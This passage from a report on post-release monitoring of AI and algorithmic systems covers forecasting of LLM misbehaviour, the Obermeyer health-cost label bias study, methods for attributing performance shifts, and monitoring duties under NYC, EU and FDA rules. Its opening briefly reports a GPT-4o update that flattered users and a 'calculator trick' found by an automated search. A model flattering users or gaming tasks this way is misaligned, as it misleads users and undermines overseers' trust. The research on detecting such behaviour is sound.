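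The evidence for true prediction is also limited. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, but these did not significantly beat either the usual tests or the assumption of no change. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Once they had corrected errors in the data, the new forecasts beat the usual tests (p = 0.047) but not the assumption of no change (p = 0.66).

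To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live system rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are especially hard to imitate because web pages and files change. In a separate test on programming work, a language model imitated the tools. When it had the original conversation, the code and records of past tool results, another model could no longer tell real runs from simulated ones.

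Outsiders can use the method with public data, but it is less accurate. Its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data.

It is uncertain whether the method would have caught the April 2025 update. Sycophancy is not among the 20 categories, and the forecast for a related one, emotional reliance, was too low by a factor of three. The researchers' automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour might have found sycophancy. When they ran that search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, it found the calculator trick, which had first appeared with that model. OpenAI's simulations could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, but sycophancy in April 2025 was probably more common than that. However, the method simulates only one reply at a time, so it cannot show how a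 user changes over weeks of flattery. In its first account, OpenAI said it had failed to consider something close to this.

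## The health-care cost algorithm, and methods for tracing a disparity to its cause

OpenAI offered only a tentative explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Researchers have much better evidence about an algorithm that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the label it predicts and the patients' later medical records to trace a racial disparity to one choice by the developers.

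The hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use risk-scoring tools to decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

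To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

### How the researchers ruled out other causes

The algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year, and hospitals treat that prediction as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues checked several other explanations for the disparity before attributing it to the use of cost as the label.

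| Possible cause | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm uses race | Its list of inputs | The developers had left race out |
| It predicts costs badly for Black patients | Actual costs at the same score | At the median score, $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients |
| Counts of diagnoses are misleading | Blood pressure and laboratory results | At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia |
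| The care programme had changed the health measures | Separate tests of the programme's effect | No large effect |
| Black patients have cheaper illnesses | Costs for patients with the same specific illnesses | Black patients still cost $1,144 less a year |

Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient with five conditions and a White patient with four might therefore both cost $10,000. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly would give them the same score.

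The reasons for the lower spending are less certain. All the patients had insurance, but some may have had trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Others may have distrusted doctors or received less care from them. The study could not determine how much of the $1,801 difference each of these factors explained.

A monitor that compared predicted with actual costs by race would have found little wrong in any month. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that a conventional validation would have approved cost as a label. Unlike the surgical models at the VA, this algorithm had not drifted. Its development tests were a good guide to its accuracy at predicting costs in use, but they did not measure how well it would find the sickest patients.

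### What a different label changed

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, with the same method and without race as an input, and changed only the label. For each model, they then examined the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
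|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. This group accounted for less of the hospital's spending but more of its patients' illness than the group selected by predicted cost. The Black share rose less than in the earlier simulation, which used patients' actual health rather than predictions of it.

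Doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled in the programme. Choosing patients at random from the same score bands would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9 per cent.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the maker then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

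That figure probably overstates how well the new label works, because the algorithm was trained and judged on the same measure, chronic conditions. Diagnoses also depend on access to care, since a patient who never sees a doctor will have no recorded conditions. The laboratory results reduce this concern for the original finding, but the test of the new label did not use them.

Choosing cost made some sense, because one aim of the programmes is to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital, and total cost measures the risk of those crises poorly.

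### What happened after the study

The day after publication, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro was the algorithm studied. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" (quoted in Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* described the letter as the first step in an investigation. UnitedHealth defended the product (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019).

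When the study came out, the researchers were working unpaid with the maker on improvements for a future version. The 84 per cent reduction therefore comes from a test and does not show that any patient received different care. The researchers also offered free help with removing bias from other health-care algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*.

Later work has tried to catch biased labels earlier. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure called AEquity on the same problem and reports that 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. This comparison is possible only if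 the alternative labels have been recorded. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which inputs to give a model when its label is biased.

### Dividing a change among its causes

The cost algorithm's disparity had one main source in its design, and it was there from the start. When performance changes after release, several causes may be acting at once. Attribution means dividing the observed change among them. Here is an invented example of a clinic's model:

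| | At release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients, share of all patients | 20% | 50% |
| Error rate, younger patients | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate, older patients | 20% | 26% |
| Total error rate | 8.0% | 15.5% |

The mix of patients has changed, and so has the relation between inputs and outcome among older patients. To separate the two, an analyst calculates what the total error would have been if only one of them had changed:

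- With the new mix and the old error rates, it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20, or 12.5 per cent.
- With the old mix and the new error rates, it is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 26, or 9.2 per cent.

The total rose by 7.5 points, but the share due to each cause depends on which one the analyst changes first.

| Order | Points due to the mix | Points due to the changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 4.5 (from 8.0 to 12.5) | 3.0 (from 12.5 to 15.5) |
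| Relation first | 6.3 (from 9.2 to 15.5) | 1.2 (from 8.0 to 9.2) |
| Average | 5.4 | 2.1 |

The two orders differ by 1.8 points, which exist only because both changes happened. Older patients' share of the total rose by 30 percentage points, and each of those extra patients also faces an error rate 6 points higher than before (0.3 × 6 = 1.8). Each order assigns all 1.8 points to whichever change comes second, while the average of the two orders splits them equally. This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the clinic makes it the correct one.

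Attribution also depends on the measure. The change in the mix caused most of the rise in total error, but the fairness gap between older and younger patients grew from 15 to 21 points entirely because of the changed relation.

### Shapley attribution with a causal graph

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, extended this calculation to many causes. An analyst first draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, arrows might run from age to vital signs, and from both of these to death. The graph divides the data into one part for each variable, given its direct causes:

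P(age) × P(vital signs | age) × P(death | age, vital signs).

Each part can switch separately from its old form to its new one. The attribution to a part is

the average, over all orders of switching, of (error just after the part switches − error just before).

These attributions always add up to the total change. Individual attributions can be negative, which is useful because an improvement in one part can hide harm from another. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so large graphs require approximations.

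Most combinations, such as new ages with old vital signs, describe patients who never existed, so the method simulates them by reweighting old records. In the clinic example, each older patient from the first period would count 2.5 times (0.5 / 0.2) and each younger one 0.625 times (0.5 / 0.8), which gives the 12.5 per cent above. With many inputs, an analyst trains classifiers to tell old records from new ones and calculates the weights from their predictions.

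Zhang and colleagues tried this on a model trained on intensive care patients in the Midwest and tested on patients in the South. They had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age was one cause of the drop in performance. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, rose by 0.0366, and they attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 per cent, to age. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss of performance by 36.6 per cent, more than retraining on the merged data did. This supports the method's diagnosis of age, but the true shares of the other causes are unknown.

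The method makes three demanding assumptions:

- The graph is correct, and the records include every variable in it.
- The parts change independently of one another.
- The old data contain every kind of patient found in the new data. No weighting can produce 90-year-olds from records that stop at 80.

An analyst who uses the wrong causal graph can attribute a rise in a model's error to the wrong cause. Suppose a model predicts a measure of illness as half the value of a test result, and the averages of the illness measure and the test result both rise from 2 to 4. The change began with the illness if the illness causes the test result, but it began with the test result if the test measures a cause of the illness, such as exposure to a poison. Zhang and colleagues worked out a simple version in which the average squared error rises by 3 in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from the size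 of the rise which graph is correct.

### Decomposition over shared inputs

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a simpler division that needs no causal graph. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome is measurable only for kinds of people who appear in both datasets. They therefore construct a shared population, which gives each kind of person x a weight proportional to

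p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p is that kind's share of the old data and q its share of the new data. In the clinic example, the shared population is 68 per cent younger and 32 per cent older. The analyst then moves from the old data to the new in three steps.

| Step | Total error in the example | Remedy if this step is large |
|---|---|---|
| Old patients to shared patients, with the old relation | 8.0% to 9.8% | Reweight the existing training data |
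| Old relation to new relation, among shared patients | 9.8% to 11.7% | Collect new outcome data or add a missing input |
| Shared patients to new patients, with the new relation | 11.7% to 15.5% | Collect data on kinds of patients who used to be rare |

The first and third steps together assign 5.6 points to the mix, and the second assigns 1.9 to the changed relation. These results are close to the Shapley figures of 5.4 and 2.1. The shared population can also reasonably be defined using the smaller of p and q as the weight, which gives 5.8 and 1.7. Cai and colleagues found that such choices rarely altered their conclusions, but an analyst should not treat the decimal places as meaningful.

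They tested the method on models that predict whether a person has a job. One model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66 per cent accurate on the general population. The method attributed most of the loss in accuracy to the third step, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73 per cent. Another model's training data included all ages but too many young people. The first step accounted for more of the loss in this model, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent.

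A third test shows how a missing variable can look like a changed relation between inputs and outcome. A model trained in West Virginia to predict employment was 70 per cent accurate there but 61 per cent in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland are more educated on average, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of employment in the two states. The method attributed much of the loss in accuracy to a changed relation. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent without any training data from Maryland. The decomposition can help people decide where to look, but they still have to guess which variable is missing.

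### Finding the affected subgroup first

Both methods explain an average, which can hide a severe loss in performance in one group. SHIFT, the method from *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered more than a tolerable loss, either because its inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. The analyst chooses the minimum subgroup size and the tolerable loss. If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables could explain the loss.

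The researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicts readmission, trained at an academic hospital and moved to one serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 per cent on average but by 15.4 per cent in a subgroup that made up 42 per cent of the new patients. For both kinds of shift, the leading explanation was the number of emergency visits, which the researchers found the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After they corrected this data error, which retraining would have treated as a difference between patients, SHIFT no longer detected a subgroup harmed by changed inputs.

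SHIFT does not require a detailed causal graph and is designed to work with smaller datasets than some other methods need. In simulations with 8,000 records from each setting, however, it detected a harmful change in inputs 94 per cent of the time but a harmful change in the relation only 56 per cent. Its second stage keeps a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset may leave many variables on the list that do not explain the change.

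### When several shifts occur at once

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from the United States and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points among US patients and 12.86 among Colombian patients, so the US gap was a poor guide to the model's fairness in Colombia.

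To find out what had changed, they drew a causal graph and tested each variable in it. They reweighted the two datasets until the variable's direct causes matched, then checked whether the variable itself still differed. All three parts of the graph had changed:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
- Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency.
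- Among patients with the same condition, age and sex, the images differed. For example, cases of one benign growth in older women had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

If only the age mix had changed, accuracy within each age group would have stayed about the same. If only base rates had changed, equalized odds would still have held, as Asiaee and Aryan proved. With all three changes together, no such guarantee applies. The tests show which shifts were present but not how much each contributed to the 12 extra points.

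The second case shows how correcting a disparity in one setting can widen it in another. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units at a Boston hospital and tested it on 10,442 in the same hospital's cardiac units. The model predicted which patients would stay more than three days. Its accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but it was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units and more accurate for them in the cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates by age in the general units. The accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points in those units but grew to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

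Age, existing illnesses and treatments all differed between the two kinds of unit. Schrouff and colleagues think the main driver was the reason for admission, which the model did not have and their graph did not include.

### What attribution cannot settle

The most basic limit of these methods, as the missing reason for admission shows, is that they can divide a change only among recorded variables. They attribute the effect of an unrecorded cause to another variable, as happened with education in the West Virginia model, so the results do not show that anything is missing. The cost algorithm is a harder case because if the hospital had kept only cost records, an analyst could have run every method above and found almost no racial disparity to explain.

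Performance may also decline partly because the new population is harder to predict. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) points out that this can be true even for a perfect model. In the clinic example, the error rate for older patients rose from 20 to 26 per cent. If the best possible model would now make errors on 24 per cent of them, retraining could recover at most 2 of the 6 points. Nobody knows the best possible error rate for real patients, but a model trained on plenty of new data gives a rough estimate.

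The data also cannot settle a dispute about the causal graph. Many different graphs can produce the same dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge, as Kusner and Loftus explain in a 2020 *Nature* comment reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They recommend stating assumptions about unobserved variables openly and testing how much the conclusions depend on them. An analyst with two plausible graphs can at least run the attribution with both, and the dispute matters less if age is the largest cause either way.

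Finally, statistics can attribute error to its causes but cannot divide responsibility for it. An analyst may attribute 5.4 points to a change in the clinic's patients, but this does not show whether the developer should have tested on older people or the clinic should have checked before admitting more of them. In the cost case, the maker chose the label, the industry treated it as standard, hospitals used the scores as a measure of need, and unequal access to care made the label unfair. New York's regulators addressed their letter to the insurer because, as Becker's Hospital Review reported, state law prohibits insurers from relying on discriminatory algorithms.

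### Records that make tracing possible

Obermeyer and colleagues credit the result to their unusual access. Outsiders can often document a disparity, but without the training data and the label they can only guess at its cause. In Amsterdam, for example, journalists received only totals for each group, and no one has explained why the welfare model's bias reversed.

| Record | What it helps to find |
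|---|---|
| The source of each input and the code that extracts it | A difference in recording, such as the two counts of emergency visits |
| The exact definition of the label, and who or what assigns it | A proxy that suits one group better than another |
| At least one other measure of what the system is for | A label that is accurate but wrong, such as cost |
| Each model version, with its training data and objective | Harm from an update, such as a new reward signal |
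| Scores before the threshold, and every threshold with its dates | A changed cut-off that looks like a changed model |

Records of where data came from cannot replace tests of the model. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that such records can identify a broken component but do not show how much it harms predictions. One slightly outdated input may do far more damage than a whole group of missing columns.

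Experiments by Leest and colleagues also show why an analyst needs to know the source of a shift before estimating its effect. They used data from a music streaming service whose model predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less or because the database fails to match listeners to their activity. They simulated both and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by reweighting old records. When people listened less, the average error of the estimate was 0.01. When the matching failed, it was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that nothing had changed, because the reweighting treated active users with missing records as if they were likely to leave.

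With the right records, an organisation can sometimes replace estimates with a direct test, because it can run an old version on new cases. Suppose a hospital's fairness gap in false positive rates grew from 3 points in March to 9 in June. In between, the hospital took over a clinic, installed a new version of the model and lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Here are invented results from rerunning the model:

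| Patients | Version | Threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Old | 0.5 | 3 points |
| June | Old | 0.5 | 4 points |
| June | New | 0.5 | 5 points |
| June | New | 0.4 | 9 points |

In this order, the threshold change accounts for 4 of the 6 points, and the hospital could reverse it the same day. The hospital should also try the other orders, as in the Shapley calculation, because the new threshold may do more harm with the new version than with the old one. If the hospital had overwritten the old version, it could still have calculated the gap in the first and last rows, but it would have had no direct way to separate the effect of the update from that of the new patients.

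## Legal duties to monitor after release: New York City, the European Union and US medical devices

An organisation can trace a harm only if someone has measured the system in use and kept the records. Many organisations will do neither unless a law requires it. Three regimes take different approaches. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring software. The European Union (EU) will require developers to monitor high-risk systems under their own plans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's model changes in advance.

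| | New York City | European Union | US medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must measure | Selection rates by sex and race | Whether the system still meets the law's requirements, such as accuracy | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, plus any tests in an approved change plan |
| How often | Once a year | Throughout the system's life, with no set interval | No general schedule |
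| Who does it | An independent auditor | The developer | The manufacturer |
| What triggers a new check | The passing of a year | A substantial modification or a serious incident | A model change or a reportable event |
| Start | July 2023 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in force |

### New York City's annual bias audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores or classifies people for hiring or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results, and must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, called the law one of the first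 in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The auditor must calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Here is an invented example:

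| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 0.80 |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selects 260 of the 600 men and 260 of the 600 women, so the ratio by sex is 1.00. By race it is 0.89 (40 per cent of Black applicants against 45 per cent of White ones). Only the combined categories show that Black women do much worse than everyone else. Amsterdam's published figures could not show this kind of pattern for migrant women.

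An employer with these results could publish them and keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. But discrimination laws still apply, and federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so publishing a ratio of 0.60 could invite a lawsuit.

The impact ratio compares flag rates between groups, so it tests for demographic parity. Employers can calculate it without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which they never learn. However, the ratio cannot show whether the tool turns away good candidates from one group more often than from another.

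Small groups make the ratio unreliable. With 200 Black women among the applicants, a 95 per cent interval around a ratio of 0.60 runs from about 0.47 to 0.76, but with 20 it runs from about 0.3 to 1.2. The published summary must include the number of applicants in each category, so a reader can calculate the interval, but the law does not require the auditor to do so. The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

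An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers only if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling gives a more precise estimate of the tool's average behaviour across employers, but the tool may behave differently for one company's applicants.

### How many employers comply

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that their staff rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. Employers make that decision themselves and do not have to publish it, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

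New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one.

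The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), partly explains the difference. The department struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and job applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them. A system that relies on complaints will therefore miss the employers that disclose least. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department kept incomplete records, reviewed audits inadequately and did little proactive enforcement. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations.

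The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so fines for a year of daily use could in principle exceed $500,000. These fines are not trivial, but the small chance of detection weakens their deterrent effect.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places most of its duties on providers, the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Organisations that use a system are called deployers. The strictest rules concern high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and public benefits, as well as AI in products such as medical devices.

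Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. They must use these data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, which cover accuracy, robustness and the examination of training data for bias. According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, this monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

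The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or a monitoring interval. The provider sets out its method in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. This flexibility is useful because a sepsis model and a hiring tool need different measures, but it also lets a provider choose whichever measure makes its system look stable.

The EU originally intended to prescribe a binding template for these plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers argued that this change would let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations, but it may also make plans from different providers hard to compare.

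Article 73 covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as events that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which include laws against discrimination
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which is sensible because tracing a cause can take a long time.

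Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence, because if a company overwrote a faulty model before anyone had examined it, nobody could make the comparison between old and new versions described in the previous section.

These deadlines suit sudden events better than slow ones. In Cook County's northern suburbs, the fairness of property valuations worsened gradually over three years, with no single day on which an incident occurred. If a provider of a high-risk system never compares groups, it may never become aware of a discriminatory pattern. The reporting duty therefore depends heavily on how well the provider monitors under Article 72.

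### Reassessment after a substantial modification

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* says that changes such as a new operating system or software architecture may affect compliance.

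When a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider described in its original assessment and documentation do not count as substantial modifications. A hospital model could therefore recalibrate itself every quarter, within stated limits, without a new assessment each time.

The reassessment may be internal. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess their own systems in most of the listed areas, including hiring and public benefits. Only some biometric systems and certain products require assessment by an independent body. In *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026), Diakopoulos argues that when a product team audits its own work, "evaluation" or "assurance" is a better name than "audit".

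Article 43 also requires reassessment only when the system changes. A model that stays the same while its users change would never trigger a reassessment, however unfair it became. The provider would have to notice the problem through its own monitoring.

### Which EU duties apply today

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are outside those sections, so they formally apply already, but no one has to comply with them yet. In a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission explained that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so the Act's other duties concerning such systems have no practical effect before then.

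| Rule | Practical effect from |
|---|---|
| Articles 43, 72 and 73, for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 43, 72 and 73, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Incident reporting for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

The duty in the last row applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which can have large-scale effects. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. This is the only one of these reporting duties with practical effect today.

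According to the amending regulation, the delay was caused by late technical standards and by member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Support for incident reporting is also late. The Act required guidance by August 2025, but the Commission did not open a consultation on a draft until September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in the summer of 2026, noted that the final version had not yet appeared and that only a few countries had named their contact points.

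Many existing systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates. If a system was released before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once the provider significantly changes its design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, providers have a reason to avoid a major redesign, even to correct an unfair result, because it could bring the system under the full set of duties. The surgical models at the VA needed recalibration within a year, so leaving a model unchanged can do harm. A simple recalibration might not count as a significant design change, but the regulation does not settle the question.

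### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the FDA before it makes a significant change to a medical device. This requirement is poorly suited to a model that may need retraining every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain approval for a set of future changes when it first submits the device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

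The plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned modifications, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might contain the following:

- Modifications: retrain the model up to twice a year on images from new brands of scanner.
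- Method: test each version on images that the developers did not use in training, and release it only if sensitivity is at least 90 per cent overall and has not fallen by more than 3 points for either sex or any age group.
- Impact: explain that retraining could help patients at newly equipped hospitals but harm those at hospitals with older scanners, and show how the tests would reveal this.

The plan allows the company to release a new version without another submission only if that version passes. Teaching the model to detect pneumonia as well would fall outside the plan and require a new submission. The plans are available under all three of the FDA's main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

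Checking a limit for each group requires a lot of data. To measure a sensitivity of about 90 per cent to within 3 percentage points, a company needs roughly 384 true cases in each group. If 2 per cent of X-rays show a collapsed lung, that means about 19,000 images per group. A plan with a looser limit would need fewer images but could miss a real decline.

A change plan also applies only when the manufacturer updates the model. Such plans are voluntary, and a manufacturer without one can leave a model unchanged even as the patients it is used on change. The binding rules for devices in general concern harm, and manufacturers must usually report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction within 30 days of learning that their device may be involved. A model that misses slightly more cases in one group each year may never lead to an event that anyone connects to the device.

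The FDA has mostly encouraged manufacturers to monitor how AI devices perform in use, rather than requiring it. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers report results by subgroup and describe how they would monitor performance. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect drift, but the request imposed no duties. The FDA can order follow-up studies of some higher-risk devices, but this is not a general monitoring requirement for AI.

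There is little public evidence about authorised devices. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers the FDA's summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023.

| What the summary contained | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity of the people in the tests | 3.6% |
| Age of the people in the tests | 18.4% |
| A prospective study for surveillance after release | 9.0% |

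Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than appears in these summaries. But a hospital checking a device's performance on one group of its own patients will usually find no published baseline for that group to compare against.

### Fixed dates or events

A fixed date lets an employer budget for an audit and book an auditor in advance. It is also relatively easy to enforce, because an official can check on a company's website whether the audit is more than a year old, without understanding the model. Deciding whether a modification was "substantial" requires technical documents and often an argument with the provider.

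Checks on fixed dates can miss changes that happen between them. COVID-19 disrupted sepsis alerts within weeks, and providers can replace a language model well before an annual audit of it expires. Local Law 144 does not expressly require a new audit when a vendor updates its model.

Annual averages can also understate a recent change. Suppose a tool selects 40 per cent of men all year, but an update in July lowers the rate for women from 40 to 30 per cent. If equal numbers apply in each half of the year, the audit will show a selection rate of 35 per cent for women and an impact ratio of 0.88, even though the ratio since July is 0.75. Reporting results by quarter and by model version would show the drop, but the figures would be noisier.

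Event-based triggers focus monitoring on cases where something has happened. They can also respond to changes outside the system, as in Liu's proposal to time property tax audits by market movements. Their main drawback is that the regulated company usually decides whether the event has occurred, and has reasons to say it hasn't. The settlement with Meta avoided much of this problem by combining regular reports with numerical targets. Neither Local Law 144 nor the AI Act combines the two.

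Colorado's 2024 AI law would have used both kinds of trigger, requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assess their impact every year and again within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The legislature replaced the law before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that critics feared the obligations would stifle innovation, and that the new law drops the impact assessments. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

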